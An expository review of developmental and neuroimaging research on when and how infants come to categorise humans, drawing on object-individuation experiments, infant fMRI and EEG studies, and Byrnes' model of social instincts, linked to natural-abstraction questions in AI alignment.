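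A duck and a ball are on opposite sides of the animate/inanimate boundary, as are the toy elephant and toy truck that Xu and Carey also used. According to Spriet and colleagues, infants notice this boundary at four months. Xu and Carey would reply that a baby can notice that something is animal-shaped without thinking of it as "an animal". If so, much of the evidence from infants looking at pictures is about properties they can see, and reveals little about which kinds of thing they believe exist.

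Learning words may help. Among 23 ten-month-olds tested with familiar objects, those whose parents thought they understood two or three of the objects' names looked equally at one and two objects, while those thought to know at most one name preferred two. Xu and Carey treat the link as preliminary because the sample is small and the parents were guessing. Words can't be essential, because *Why Not Just Features*, a critical review of this research, reports similar abilities in nonhuman primates. Futó, Téglás and colleagues (2010) found in *Communicative Function Demonstration induces kind-based artifact representation in preverbal infants* that showing infants what an artefact is for can also lead them to represent it as a kind before they can talk.

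### The human first hypothesis

Bonatti and colleagues (2002), in *The Human First Hypothesis*, argued that Xu and Carey had left out the kind that matters most to a baby. They ran a similar task with a humanlike object and a non-humanlike one, and ten-month-olds correctly expected two objects. The infants also succeeded with a humanlike object and a doglike one, but failed with two different humanlike objects. Bonatti and colleagues concluded that "human" is one of the first kinds infants use to count objects.

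The failure with two humanlike objects strengthens this argument. If infants had responded to any large difference in appearance, they might have succeeded there too, because the dolls differed in features such as skin colour and hair. They seem to have ignored these differences because both dolls were the same kind of thing. But this also means the infants didn't use these features to tell one individual from another, which people do all the time.

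Three years later, *What Face Inversion Does to Infants' Counting Abilities* reported a follow-up. The researchers tested 36 ten-month-olds and 36 twelve-month-olds using puppets that were identical except for their heads. Infants of both ages failed to infer that there were two puppets when both heads were upright, but succeeded when one was upside down. The researchers think the infants treated the upside-down head as an object and the upright one as a human.

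The failure at 12 months is surprising because infants that age can count a ball and a bottle as two objects, and can tell faces apart much earlier. It suggests that they group upright faces together before they use the differences between them.

The selection of infants makes the success harder to interpret. The task relies on infants initially looking longer at two objects than at one, so the researchers dropped those who looked longer at one puppet before the test began. A baby's score on a couple of trials is partly luck, so a group selected for preferring two puppets will tend to drift back towards the average, which would look like success in this task. Among ten-month-olds, the rule removed 16 of 35 infants from the experiment with mixed heads and seven of 31 from the one with upright heads. The drift would therefore have been larger where the researchers predicted success. At 12 months,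 the numbers removed were closer (eight of 29 and six of 29) and the pattern of results was the same, so this drift is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

If the result holds, it shows how narrow the infants' category is. A person hanging upside down is still a person, but the infants apparently stopped treating the head as human when it was inverted. That would be a mistake if their category were *Homo sapiens*, but not if it were based on upright faces. The researchers also acknowledge that infants may not be counting at all. An upright face and an object activate different networks in the brain, and when one of them disappears, the active network may have nothing to match it.

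In *Infants' Individuation of Faces by Gender*, Pickron and Cheries (2019) replaced the dolls with photographs of real people. An experimenter pulled a picture out of a box and put it back, did the same with a second picture, then secretly removed one and let the infant search the box. When the pictures were a human face and a version with shapes in place of its features, 12-month-olds searched for 3.8 seconds after finding one picture, compared with 2.2 seconds when there had only ever been one. Thirty of the 38 infants searched longer when there had been two. With a man's face and a woman's face, the two times were almost identical (2.14 and 2.11 seconds). Only 24-month-olds treated a man and a woman as two individuals.

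These results support the claim that infants group human faces together. They are weaker evidence that infants distinguish humans from other animals, because the non-human picture was a human head without a normal face. An infant could pass the test using any category of things with faces.

### Human or agent?

Infants might also succeed because they see one thing as an agent and the other as a mere object. Surian and Caldi (2010), in *Infants' individuation of agents and inert objects*, tested this with ten-month-olds. When a flexible, self-moving agent and an inert object appeared in turn from behind a screen, infants looked longer if the screen then revealed only one thing, because they had expected two. When two different agents appeared, infants showed no preference between one thing and two.

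Bonatti and colleagues found the same pattern with humanlike objects. Infants succeeded when the two objects were on opposite sides of a boundary and failed when both were on the same side. Here the boundary was between agents and inert things, so nothing had to look human. This boundary may also explain why Xu and Carey's infants failed with an elephant and a truck. An experimenter moved both toys along a track at a steady speed, so neither behaved like an agent. Xu and Carey had left open whether infants would succeed with a living, moving thing and an inanimate one.

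The distinction between agents and objects could therefore explain infants' success with a doll and an artefact. It explains the result with the doll and the toy dog less well, because infants should treat both as agents or neither. The case for a specifically human category before 12 months depends heavily on this contrast between the doll and the dog.

Even there, infants may need very little knowledge to succeed. Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that infants individuate two objects whenever they have represented them under different descriptions, and that almost any descriptions will do. In their experiments, nine-month-olds succeeded with sparse descriptions drawn from still arrays of shapes, and 14-month-olds with the temporary roles that objects had played in an earlier event. A ten-month-old could therefore tell a doll from a toy dog by representing one as having a flat face and the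 other as having a snout.

Infants can also individuate agents without putting them in different kinds. In *What is behind the screen*, Bródy, Oláh and colleagues (2022) showed 10-month-olds two different-looking figures that emerged one at a time from behind a screen. Infants expected two figures behind the screen only when each had approached a different target, which was evidence that they had different preferences. In *Examining Infants' Individuation of Others by Sociomoral Disposition*, 11-month-olds who saw one helpful act and one obstructive act inferred that there were two puppets, even though the puppets looked identical.

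A helper and a hinderer are two individuals of the same kind, so infants can succeed in these tasks without distinguishing one kind from another. These infants were tracking what someone wanted or how someone behaved. That is closer to a concept of a person than anything about faces, but they applied it to puppets and simple figures.

### What infants expect beyond looks

Other experiments test what infants infer about things they can't see. In *Animacy cues facilitate 10-month-olds' categorization of novel objects with similar insides*, Anderson, Meagher and colleagues (2018) gave 58 ten-month-olds a series of unfamiliar objects that looked different on the outside but had the same insides. They then gave each infant a new object that belonged with the series and another that didn't. The infants grouped the objects by their insides when the objects had eyes, but not when the objects had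 no added feature or had a plastic spoon on top.

The spoons also gave the objects something visible in common, so if any shared decoration could hold the group together, they should have worked as well as the eyes. The infants seem to have taken eyes as a sign that insides were worth attending to. This goes beyond liking to look at eyes, because the infants were using them as a clue to what else the objects shared. But the objects weren't human, so the clue applied to animate things in general.

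Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, list many other clues infants could use: faces, body parts, body covering, animal-like locomotion and the ability to start moving unaided. People and other animals share most of these. Eight-month-olds are surprised when a self-moving agent turns out to be hollow, even if it doesn't look human.

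Infants don't always need to see a face, either. Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2007), in *Knowing Who Dunnit*, found that infants of nine and a half months used the position of a human hand, but not that of a toy train, to predict a later movement. So the infants recognised that a hand could make things happen even without the rest of the person. They gave an unfamiliar puppet the same role, which again suggests a category of agents.

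The clearest evidence of an expectation specific to humans involves speech. Vouloumanos, Druhen and colleagues (2009), in *Five-month-old infants' identification of the sources of vocalizations*, showed infants still pictures of faces while playing sounds. Five-month-olds looked longer at human faces when they heard speech than when they heard monkey or duck calls. They also looked longer at rhesus monkey faces when they heard monkey calls, but did not match duck calls to duck faces.

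These infants knew, or guessed, something about humans that a still picture doesn't show. Familiarity doesn't explain the whole pattern, because they had probably met ducks more often than monkeys. But it could explain why they matched speech to human faces, since babies hear people talk every day. The infants didn't match other human sounds specifically to human faces, as they should have if they had a general concept of humans as the source of human noises. The study also involved only a dozen infants, according to National Geographic's *Infants match human words to human faces*, which is another reason for caution.

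The success with monkeys may reflect a broader ability to match faces with voices across species, which infants apparently lose as they specialise. Lewkowicz and Ghazanfar (2006), in *The decline of cross-species intersensory perception in human infants*, showed infants pairs of monkey faces making different calls, and played one of the calls. Infants of four and six months looked at the matching face, but those of eight and ten months didn't. The same skill may not explain both results, though, because these infants could use the movement of the monkeys' mouths, while Vouloumanos and colleagues used still faces.

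*Early Attention to Animacy* also reviews evidence that nine-week-olds smile and vocalise more at a person than at a doll, even when they are equally familiar with both. Because only the person can respond to a baby's smile, infants may be distinguishing things that respond from things that don't. The finding is still a reason not to assume that infants take dolls for people. The ten-month-olds who treated a doll as something other than a dog may have known that it was only shaped like a person.

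### Why the methods give different dates

The methods disagree partly because they ask different things of an infant, and partly because each uses its own version of "human".

| Method | Evidence of a category | Result for humans | What else the category might be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarisation with cats or people | A new kind of thing seems novel | At 3–4 months, "human" takes in cats | Upright animal bodies, with people as the model |
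| Matching faces and sounds (Vouloumanos and colleagues) | Longer looking when face and sound go together | At 5 months, speech goes with human faces | A learned link between speech and one type of face |
| Objects behind a screen (Bonatti and colleagues) | Surprise at finding only one object | At 10 months, a doll and a toy dog make two | Upright, flat faces |
| Pairs of varied pictures (Spriet and colleagues) | More uneven looking across the boundary | At 19 months, people form a group | Differences in how interesting people and animals are |

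The later date comes from the widest set of pictures. To separate humans from animals, infants in Spriet and colleagues' study had to group a face with a body, and a horse with a fish, from still photographs alone. An infant in the screen task only has to notice that a doll and a toy dog are different sorts of thing, which it could do without knowing what else belongs with either. Success at ten months is therefore compatible with failure until 19 months, and an infant could have a usable idea of a typical human long before it can sort unusual or partial views.

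Limited memory can also hide a category that an infant has. Comparing pictures side by side takes little memory, but in the screen task an infant has to remember something it can no longer see. Káldy and Leslie (2005) found that six-month-olds can store only one hidden object together with its shape, perhaps because the next object replaces the first in memory. A six-month-old could therefore have a category of humans and still fail to count a hidden doll and a hidden dog as two objects. In some versions of the task, infants aren't surprised when the screen comes down to reveal nothing, which suggests that they have lost track of the objects, not that they believe there is only one.

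Infants' looking behavior may also lag behind what their visual system can do. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* reports that the brain distinguishes animate from inanimate things at two months.

The evidence is stronger for broad categories, such as animate and inanimate, than for a category of humans. Infants separate animate from inanimate pictures at four months, and by ten months they use agency to count objects and eyes as a clue to hidden properties. There is some evidence for a human category before 12 months, but most of it comes from things that only look human. In the screen tasks, infants treated even a doll's head as human when it was upright, but as something else when it was upside down.

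## Brain imaging of categories in infancy

Brain imaging can reveal categories that looking times don't show, because two pictures can produce different activity in a baby's brain even if the baby has no preference between them. Researchers have used it to show that babies' brains distinguish animate from inanimate things at two months. The evidence for a category of humans comes from older babies, and nearly all of it concerns faces.

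### How activity patterns reveal categories

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity in each of thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. A picture of a cat raises the signal in some voxels and lowers it in others, which gives a pattern with one number per voxel. Researchers can calculate how strongly the patterns for two pictures correlate. If the patterns for two different cats are more similar than the patterns for a cat and a fence, the part of the brain containing those voxels responds to cats as a group.

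With many pictures, researchers make a table of how similar the patterns are for every pair. They make a second table of the similarities they would expect if the brain followed a particular rule. Under the rule "animate versus inanimate", the patterns for a cat and a crab should be similar, and those for a cat and a towel should not. The correlation between the two tables measures how well the rule fits, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect match. Animals also tend to share simple features such as a compact outline, so researchers use a partial correlation to test the rule with the influence of those features removed.

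### Animate things at two months

In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) used this method with babies who were awake in the scanner. Each picture grew larger for three seconds to hold the baby's attention, while nursery rhymes played through headphones. The researchers invited the babies back at nine months. After discarding scans with too much movement, they had data from 101 two-month-olds, 44 nine-month-olds and a comparison group of 17 adults.

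The babies saw three pictures from each of 12 categories: cats, crabs, birds, squirrels, rubber ducks, dishes, food, towels, fences, trees, shopping carts and supermarket shelves. The table shows how well two rules fitted activity in the ventral visual cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise objects. The figures are partial correlations that control for size, elongation, colour and compactness.

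| Rule | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate / inanimate | 0.198 | 0.552 | 0.657 |
| Large / small inanimate objects | 0.089 | 0.299 | 0.263 |

The animate/inanimate distinction was weak but clearly above zero at two months, and much stronger by nine months. At two months, different pictures of the same kind of thing also produced similar patterns of brain activity, so the babies' brains had some narrower groupings too.

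These results describe the babies as a group, so we can't tell from them how many of the two-month-olds had the distinction. The signal from any one infant was faint, and the structure appeared only when the researchers averaged over 14,108 pairs of scans from different babies. A baby's patterns at two months were no more like its own patterns at nine months than like another baby's, though the scans may have been too noisy to show a difference.

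O'Doherty and colleagues also left out human faces, because they wanted to test a broader range of things and earlier studies had already found brain responses to faces in infants. The pictures included no people, so the study can't show whether a two-month-old's brain separates humans from other animals.

### The rubber duck

At every age, including adulthood, the rubber duck produced patterns that grouped it with the living animals. A baby might not know that the duck isn't alive, but the adults did, so their visual cortex seems to have responded to its animal shape regardless of that knowledge.

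Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, tested this directly with 16 adults. They used nine sets of three pictures, such as a cow, a mug and a mug shaped like a cow. In some scans, the adults pressed a button to indicate whether each picture showed a living animal. Even then, activity in their ventral visual cortex was more similar between animals and lookalikes such as the cow-shaped mug than between lookalikes and ordinary objects. The front part of this area responded somewhat differently to real animals and lookalikes, but this difference was much smaller than the one between animals and ordinary objects.

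The timing of the response fits this result. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) and found that the first response to such lookalikes was very similar to the response to animals. Signs that the brain had registered the object's true identity came later and were weaker.

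In *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) used images that adults could see as either an animal or an object, so nearly all the simple visual features stayed the same. They found that the visual system still represents animacy. This is good evidence that vision does more than detect curves and textures, but seeing something as an animal is different from believing that it is alive.

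### The match with an artificial network

O'Doherty and colleagues also ran their 36 pictures through AlexNet, an artificial neural network for recognising images, and made the same kind of similarity table from its internal activity. At every age, a trained network matched the brain better than an untrained one. The network's later layers, which combine simple features into more complex ones, matched the ventral visual cortex best. The pattern of correlations with the infants' brains was similar for a version trained on labelled pictures and one trained without labels.

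The researchers conclude that a learner can pick up the features behind these categories from regularities in what it sees. This gives some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a baby and a computer program grouped the same pictures in similar ways. *Functionally analogous body- and animacy-responsive areas are present in the dog* reports that in dogs, as in humans, animate things produce more similar patterns of brain activity than inanimate things do. But dogs and humans share ancestors, so they may have inherited this distinction rather than developed it independently.

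The network's results show that the categories can be learned, but not that the babies learned them. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether two months of seeing was enough or whether the brain can distinguish categories from birth. They doubt that experience explains everything, because two-month-olds have blurry vision and see colour poorly. They suggest that evolution may have prepared the cortex to separate categories in general, leaving the details to be learned.

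The match may also fail for unusual objects. Bracci and colleagues tested two other networks, and both grouped the cow-shaped mug with inanimate objects, as people do when they judge what it is. The visual cortex treats such objects as animals. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues tried several ways of training networks to do the same in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (2024), and only explicit training on animal-shaped objects worked. So two learners can group cats and fences the same way but differ on a mug with a cow's head. This matters a good deal for natural-abstraction optimism, since the hope is that care would reach the right things in odd cases as well as ordinary ones.

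### Human faces and ape faces

Peykarjou, Hoehl and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid Categorization of Human and Ape Faces in 9-Month-Old Infants*, did compare humans with another species. They showed babies about six faces a second while recording EEG. Every fifth face was an ape's, and the rest were human. If the brain treats the apes as different, its activity should contain a rhythm at the rate they appear, about 1.2 times a second. Because the faces also changed from one picture to the next, this rhythm would stand out only if the brain treated different humans as alike.

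The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 22 babies and then with 19 others. In the second version they matched the two sets of pictures for brightness and size, and for how much these varied. The response was 6.0 microvolts when an ape appeared among humans and 3.2 when a human appeared among apes. It was statistically significant in nine of ten babies in the first case and seven of nine in the second. When the faces were upside down, the responses fell to 2.7 and 0.1. Turning a picture upside down doesn't change its brightness or colours, so the babies' brains must have been using something about the layout of upright faces.

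Peykarjou and colleagues think ape faces produced the stronger response because the babies were so used to human faces that an ape face stood out after a run of human ones. However, the same imbalance appeared with upside-down faces, so part of it may come from simple visual differences between the two species' faces.

This seems to conflict with the evidence that infants include cats in their category of humans at three to four months. But they did so only with pictures of whole bodies, while Peykarjou and colleagues used faces cropped to an oval. The nine-month-olds could also have had a narrower category simply because they were older.

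Peykarjou and colleagues describe a previous study of nine-month-olds in which an early brain response differed between faces of either species, human or ape, and house fronts, and a later response differed between human and ape faces. Infants of this age therefore seem to have a category of human faces within a broader category of faces.

In *Electrophysiological decoding captures the temporal trajectory of face categorization in infants*, Kessler and Skeide (2025) trained a computer program to tell from a baby's EEG whether the baby was looking at a picture of a human or a monkey. They tested 38 infants aged five to 13 months. Across the group, the program did better than chance from about 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared. A second program, applied to each baby separately, succeeded for 21 of the 38. But the pictures showed only two men and two macaques, with hair, ears and fur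 left in, so the program may have relied on how the brain responded to fur. The researchers accept that simple visual features probably contributed.

### Faces before limbs

A category of humans should include their bodies as well as their faces. Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, used a method much like Peykarjou's to test 45 infants, some at more than one age. The babies saw grey pictures of faces, limbs, corridors, written characters and cars. The youngest group, aged three to four months, showed no reliable response to faces. Reliable responses to faces appeared at four to six months, and to limbs and corridors at six to eight months.

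The gap suggests that infants' brains don't start with a single category that covers all the parts of a person. It also fits what babies see. Yan and colleagues cite head-camera recordings in which faces take up about 25% of what babies see in their first three months, and hands less than 10%. By 12 to 15 months, each takes up about 20%. However, the experiment included no animals, so a brain that responded to faces of every species would have given the same results.

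### Humans at one end of a scale

In adults, the visual system may represent how humanlike something is, as well as whether it is animate. Contini, Goddard and colleagues (2020), in *A humanness dimension to visual object coding in the brain*, showed 24 adults 120 pictures of things including people, animals, robots, toys and tools. They recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, which change from one millisecond to the next. Other volunteers rated how similar each thing was to a human.

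For the first 200 milliseconds, the shapes of the objects best explained which pictures produced similar activity. Between 200 and 300 milliseconds, similarity to humans was the best explanation, although grouping together everything with a face or body did almost as well. The division into animate and inanimate was among the worst explanations, partly because activity for robots was closer to activity for humans and animals than to activity for other objects.

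The raters could decide for themselves what "similar to a human" meant, so the scale might have measured only looks. Grootswagers, McKay and Varlet (2022), in *Unique contributions of perceptual and conceptual humanness to object representations*, asked some people which of two things looked more human, and others which thought or felt more like a human. Each set of answers explained a separate part of adults' brain activity. The part related to looks began about 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and the part related to minds began about 100 milliseconds later. Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, likewise found that animal-like features and how far people saw an animal as an agent contributed separately to brain activity.

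In adults' visual systems, humans therefore have a special place at one end of a scale with no obvious boundary. A robot can rank higher on the scale by looking more human or by seeming to have a mind. It is not known whether infants have such a scale, and O'Doherty's pictures can't show this because they included no people or robots.

### Why scans give earlier dates

O'Doherty and colleagues found the animate/inanimate distinction in two-month-olds, whereas the youngest infants Spriet and colleagues tested were four months old. One likely reason they found it earlier is that a scan doesn't depend on where a baby chooses to look, and Spriet's four-month-olds looked mostly at the larger picture. O'Doherty and colleagues could also control for size statistically, and they tested about four times as many two-month-olds as there were infants in each of Spriet's groups.

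Another explanation is that parts of the visual system mature at different rates. The lateral occipital cortex, towards the side of the brain, groups objects by category in adults but showed no such grouping in infants at two or nine months. The signal there was about as clear as in areas that gave consistent results, so poor measurement is unlikely to be the reason. Rhodri Cusack, who worked on the study, suggests in The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* that this area may develop slowly because it depends on learning to reach for and grasp things. If infants need this area to act on what they see, their behaviour would lag behind the development of the ventral cortex.

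Brain studies also differ on when babies begin to distinguish categories. *The Development of Global-Level Categorization* (Peykarjou, Hoehl and Pauen, 2024) found EEG responses that separated living from non-living things at four, seven and 11 months. Yet Yan and colleagues found no reliable response even to faces at three to four months. Yan's team showed grey pictures on a patterned background for less than a quarter of a second each, which is a much harder test than a colourful cat that grows for three seconds. Their youngest group also had only 17 babies.

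Studies also disagree about which kinds of features infants' categories rest on. *Visual category representations in the infant brain*, an EEG study, concludes that infants rely on features of low and intermediate complexity, while adults rely on more complex ones. O'Doherty and colleagues found complex features in the ventral cortex at two months, and suggest that the slower lateral areas may explain the EEG results.

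### What the patterns leave out

Different brain patterns for two categories show that a baby's brain holds information about those categories, but not how the baby uses it. O'Doherty asked in The Transmitter whether infants who can distinguish a cat "know what that is, what it means". None of these studies tested whether babies expect a new cat to eat, move or feel pain.

When adults saw the cow-shaped mug, their visual cortex grouped it with animals, but they knew it was a mug, and presumably none of them worried that hot coffee would hurt it. Their inferences and concern depended on knowledge that activity in this part of the brain largely didn't reflect. If an adult's visual cortex is a poor guide to what the adult would care about, a similar pattern in a two-month-old is weak evidence that the baby has a concept that care could attach to. Better evidence would come from testing whether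 the babies whose brains separate humans from apes most clearly are also the ones who expect only humans to talk.

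## How a crude detector could teach a richer concept

Newborns look at a monkey's face for about as long as a human one when the pictures are matched, but by 19 months toddlers group people separately from other animals. Theories differ on how this change happens, but most start with a crude inborn bias. Even if the bias doesn't pick out humans accurately, it can still be useful if it turns the child towards them often enough for the child to learn a richer concept of humans.

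### A bias that directs learning

Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, tried to explain why babies' preference for faces seems to dip soon after birth. In one experiment they describe, an experimenter slowly moved a head-shaped card to one side in front of newborns. The 24 babies, who were 37 minutes old on average, followed a simple drawing of a face with their eyes for 48 degrees, a scrambled face for 40 and a blank head for 21. In another experiment, older babies looked at still pictures. Five-week-olds looked equally at a face and at scrambled versions of it, while ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. By 19 weeks the preference had reversed, and 12 of 15 infants looked at the face less than at any of the other pictures.

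Morton and Johnson preferred to explain the results with two mechanisms, though following a moving card may simply be a more sensitive test. Conspec, the built-in face detector, guides newborns toward faces. Conlern learns what members of the baby's own species look like, and begins to affect looking at about two months. Testing a one-month-old with still pictures would reveal neither, because Conspec mainly affects how babies follow moving things and Conlern does not yet affect looking.

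Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2014), in *The two-process theory of face processing*, describe Conspec as a tutor for Conlern. Conspec only has to turn the baby's eyes towards faces, so that the developing cortex gets plenty of practice with them. It doesn't have to pass on any information about faces. This part of the theory could hold even if Simion and Di Giorgio are right that newborns have only general preferences, because any bias that makes babies look at faces would provide the same practice.

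The bias may not have evolved to help with learning. *Face detection mechanisms*, a review, reports that newly hatched tortoises also prefer face-like patterns. Tortoises don't look after their young, so a hatchling has no parent to find.

### Imprinting on the wrong object

The two-process theory grew out of research on imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to the first conspicuous thing it sees after hatching. Johnson and colleagues report that when no hen is present, chicks will imprint on almost any moving object larger than a matchbox, including red boxes and blue balls. In the wild they imprint on their mother, so something must normally guide this flexible learning toward her.

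The likely explanation is the chick's inborn attraction to hen-like heads. Gabriel Horn and his collaborators found evidence that this attraction is separate from the learning. They damaged a part of the chick's forebrain called the IMM. Chicks trained on a rotating red box then had a much weaker preference for it, while chicks trained on a stuffed hen were only mildly affected. The damage had spared the inborn attraction, so the second group was still drawn to hens. Nobody can run this experiment on babies, and the evidence for two separate systems in humans is less direct.

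Konrad Lorenz's goslings hatched in an incubator and, according to *Attraction to Motion* (2005), imprinted on his boots. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes suggests how this could happen. A crude detector in the gosling's brain fires at anything roughly mother-like. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, each firing trains a separate circuit to respond strongly to whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops permanently. A gosling that spent those hours with a pair of boots would keep a circuit tuned to boots, however many geese it met later. Byrnes thinks this is plausible, but he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it is correct.

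A gosling that imprints successfully learns what one goose looks like, but little about what geese have in common. Imprinting is therefore good evidence that a crude bias can steer learning towards a useful target, but not that the learner ends up with a concept of its own species.

### Agents and social partners

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks infants begin with more than a bias. In *What Babies Know* (2022), she argues that they have at least six systems of "core knowledge", each for a different part of the world, such as places or objects. Two of these apply to people. The agent system represents beings that move themselves and act to reach goals. The social system represents beings that share experiences with one another and form lasting bonds.

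Spelke's *Précis of What Babies Know* describes an experiment on the agent system. Three-month-olds watched a hand reach over a barrier and light up an object. When the barrier was gone but the hand still took the roundabout route, the infants looked longer, as if they had expected it to reach straight for the object. Infants apply similar expectations to animals and animated characters. The social system isn't specific to humans either, since newborns attend equally to a human, a monkey and a sheep that look straight at them.

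Spelke proposes that until about 10 months the two systems compete for attention, so an infant can see someone as acting on an object or as engaging with another person, but not as doing both at once. For example, nine-month-olds smile at a person who copies their aimless gestures, but not at one who copies what they do with an object. At about 10 months, infants begin to understand actions that involve both an object and a partner, such as offering a toy.

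Language may help to join the two systems. When a parent says "Look, a duck", the parent is both naming an object and inviting the baby to share an experience. A baby working out what the parent means therefore has a reason to combine the two ways of seeing people. Words are also compact, which could make it easier to hold both in mind. Spelke leans towards the view that language causes the change, but she calls the question open because learning to understand speech could instead be a result of the change.

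If Spelke is right, children build the concept of a person from two parts that each apply to other creatures too, in addition to narrowing a broad category of animate things, which Spriet and colleagues suggest they do. The role of language matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because children who get the concept with help from adults who already have it provide weaker evidence that separate learners would converge on it by themselves.

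Several psychologists think infants understand social goals much earlier. Hamlin makes this case in *Core morality?* (2023). When one puppet helps another climb a hill and a third doesn't, infants as young as three months tend to look at the helper, and six-month-olds tend to reach for it. If they understand that the helper acted for the climber's sake, they have already combined an action with a social purpose.

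Spelke (2024) replies in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* that infants may simply find the helper a more effective agent, since it gets the climber to the top after the climber has failed several times. This would explain the looking and reaching equally well, so these measures alone can't settle the dispute.

Some deaf children with hearing parents invent their own system of gestures, called homesign, without learning an established language. Susan Goldin-Meadow used research on these children to challenge Spelke's emphasis on language learning. Spelke concedes that if the children come to understand acts such as giving while inventing their gestures, then having a language matters, but learning one from other people doesn't. Animals are another difficulty for her proposal. Many birds bring food to their young, an action that involves both an object and a partner, without having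 any language.

### From a detector to sympathy

Morton and Johnson's theory is mainly about looking, and Spelke's is about understanding. Byrnes tries to explain how people come to care about one another, partly because he thinks someone may one day build an AI that works like a brain. He published his model in 2024 as *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, and a revised version appeared in May 2026.

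Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from experience, including the cortex, and a part that the genes largely wire in advance, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He places concepts in the learning part and basic drives in the wired part. Genes can specify a detector for a face-like pattern, but they can't attach an instinct to your concept of your neighbour, because your brain has to learn that concept and the genes contain no information about which pattern of activity will represent it. Byrnes calls this the symbol-grounding problem and proposes a solution with several steps.

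The wired part begins with rough detectors for human features such as faces, voices and ways of walking. Any of them can switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. The flag is named for what it evolved to detect, but it may also come on for other things, just as a detector that evolved for venomous spiders may fire at a centipede.

A learned predictor then connects the flag to concepts. It receives information about which concepts are active in the cortex and is trained to predict the flag. If the flag often comes on when the concept of a friend is active, the predictor learns the link. Its output can then switch on the flag by itself, so a letter from the friend can have some of the effect of seeing her face.

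Byrnes explains in *Social drives 1* (2025) why this has to happen before the brain calculates reward. Suppose only the sight of a suffering friend felt bad. You could stop the feeling by closing your eyes, and you would soon learn not to worry about a friend suffering out of sight. If the thought of her suffering also produces real displeasure, you never learn this.

The predictor could still learn the wrong link. If a baby is thinking about its bottle when its mother walks in, the predictor might connect the flag with bottles. Byrnes suggests that a firing detector also draws attention to whatever triggered it, so that the mother displaces the bottle from the baby's thoughts. He also suggests that the predictor learns only while attention is on sensory input, not during daydreams.

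The next step is to detect what the other person feels. When the flag comes on, it briefly turns attention away from the sensations of your own body. Any concept of a feeling active at that moment is then likely to be about the other person. If your colleague looks tense, the concept of tension becomes active, and a predictor trained on your own tension sends a signal that the wired part of the brain can use. This takes a fraction of a second and involves much less than imagining yourself in your colleague's place.

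Finally, the flag gates sympathy. If it is on when the brain receives a signal of displeasure, the brain treats the displeasure as someone else's. That displeasure feels bad and you want to help if the person counts as a friend, but it feels good if they count as an enemy. The reaction is stronger if the person seems important to you.

Byrnes is less confident about the later steps of his model. He considers his division of the brain, the detectors, the flag and the learned predictor "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the steps that involve attention and reading other people's feelings. He calls the circuit for sympathy "much more new and speculative", and oversimplified at best. Natural-abstraction optimism depends most on this last step, because it connects having a concept of a person with caring about one.

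The early steps also seem less certain than Byrnes suggests. He argues that nearly all animals must have detectors for their own species, because they mate, fight and raise young with its members. But an adult's behaviour doesn't show that its inborn detectors are specific to its species, and newly hatched chicks approach a walking cat as readily as a hen. Nobody has found the flag in the brain. Byrnes guesses that it is in the hypothalamus and suggests looking for it by tracing the connections leading out of a face detector.

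Byrnes cites a study in which rats freed a trapped rat only when they felt friendly towards it, which is some evidence that friendliness affects helping in other animals. As he points out, this behaviour can be explained without his circuit, since rats might just enjoy hearing the squeak of a happy companion.

### Misfires in both directions

Byrnes says that in some sense sympathy should apply to exactly the set of moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for their own sake. A false positive is then sympathy for something that isn't a moral patient. His examples are a person who worries about a teddy bear's suffering and Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA. By this standard, sympathy for an injured dog is not a false positive, though it would be if sympathy were supposed to apply only to humans.

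Under this model, these two false positives probably have different causes. A teddy bear has eyes and a face, which could set off an inborn detector. LaMDA had neither and produced text. If the flag came on for Lemoine, the learned predictor probably switched it on, because the conversation activated concepts that normally go with people. Learning can therefore correct some of the detector's mistakes and also add new ones.

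Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail to reach someone who deserves it:

- The observer isn't thinking about the person.
- The observer notices the person without seeing them as one, perhaps by attending to a deformity or thinking of them as a machine.
- The person counts as an enemy, so their suffering feels good.
- The person seems unimportant, which weakens the reaction.
- The observer wrongly believes that the person is doing well.

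Only one of these is a failure to see a person as a person. A slave owner, like a swindler, could have an accurate concept of a human being and still consider the suffering of the people he enslaved unimportant.

People also have a motive to create these failures. Because a friend's suffering feels bad, you can feel better by helping or by looking away, and looking away is often easier. You might also persuade yourself that the friend is fine or deserved it. Byrnes thinks people don't always do this partly because they want to be seen as compassionate. He sees much less incentive to create false positives. This account comes from theory and everyday observation, so it doesn't show how often each kind of failure happens.

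### What the detector would teach

A detector that makes mistakes could still train an accurate concept, but it could also train one that copies the mistakes. In a made-up example, a baby's face detector fires 1,000 times. Humans cause 900 of these firings, pets cause 60, and toys and pictures cause 40.

The table compares three rules that a predictor might learn. It shows how many of the firings each rule fails to predict and whether the rule would apply to three new cases. The robot has a face and drives itself around the room.

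| Rule | Firings missed | Robot | Cartoon character | Human with the face hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | no | no | yes |
| Animate | 40 | only if moving by itself is enough | no | yes |
| Has a face | 0 | yes | yes | no |

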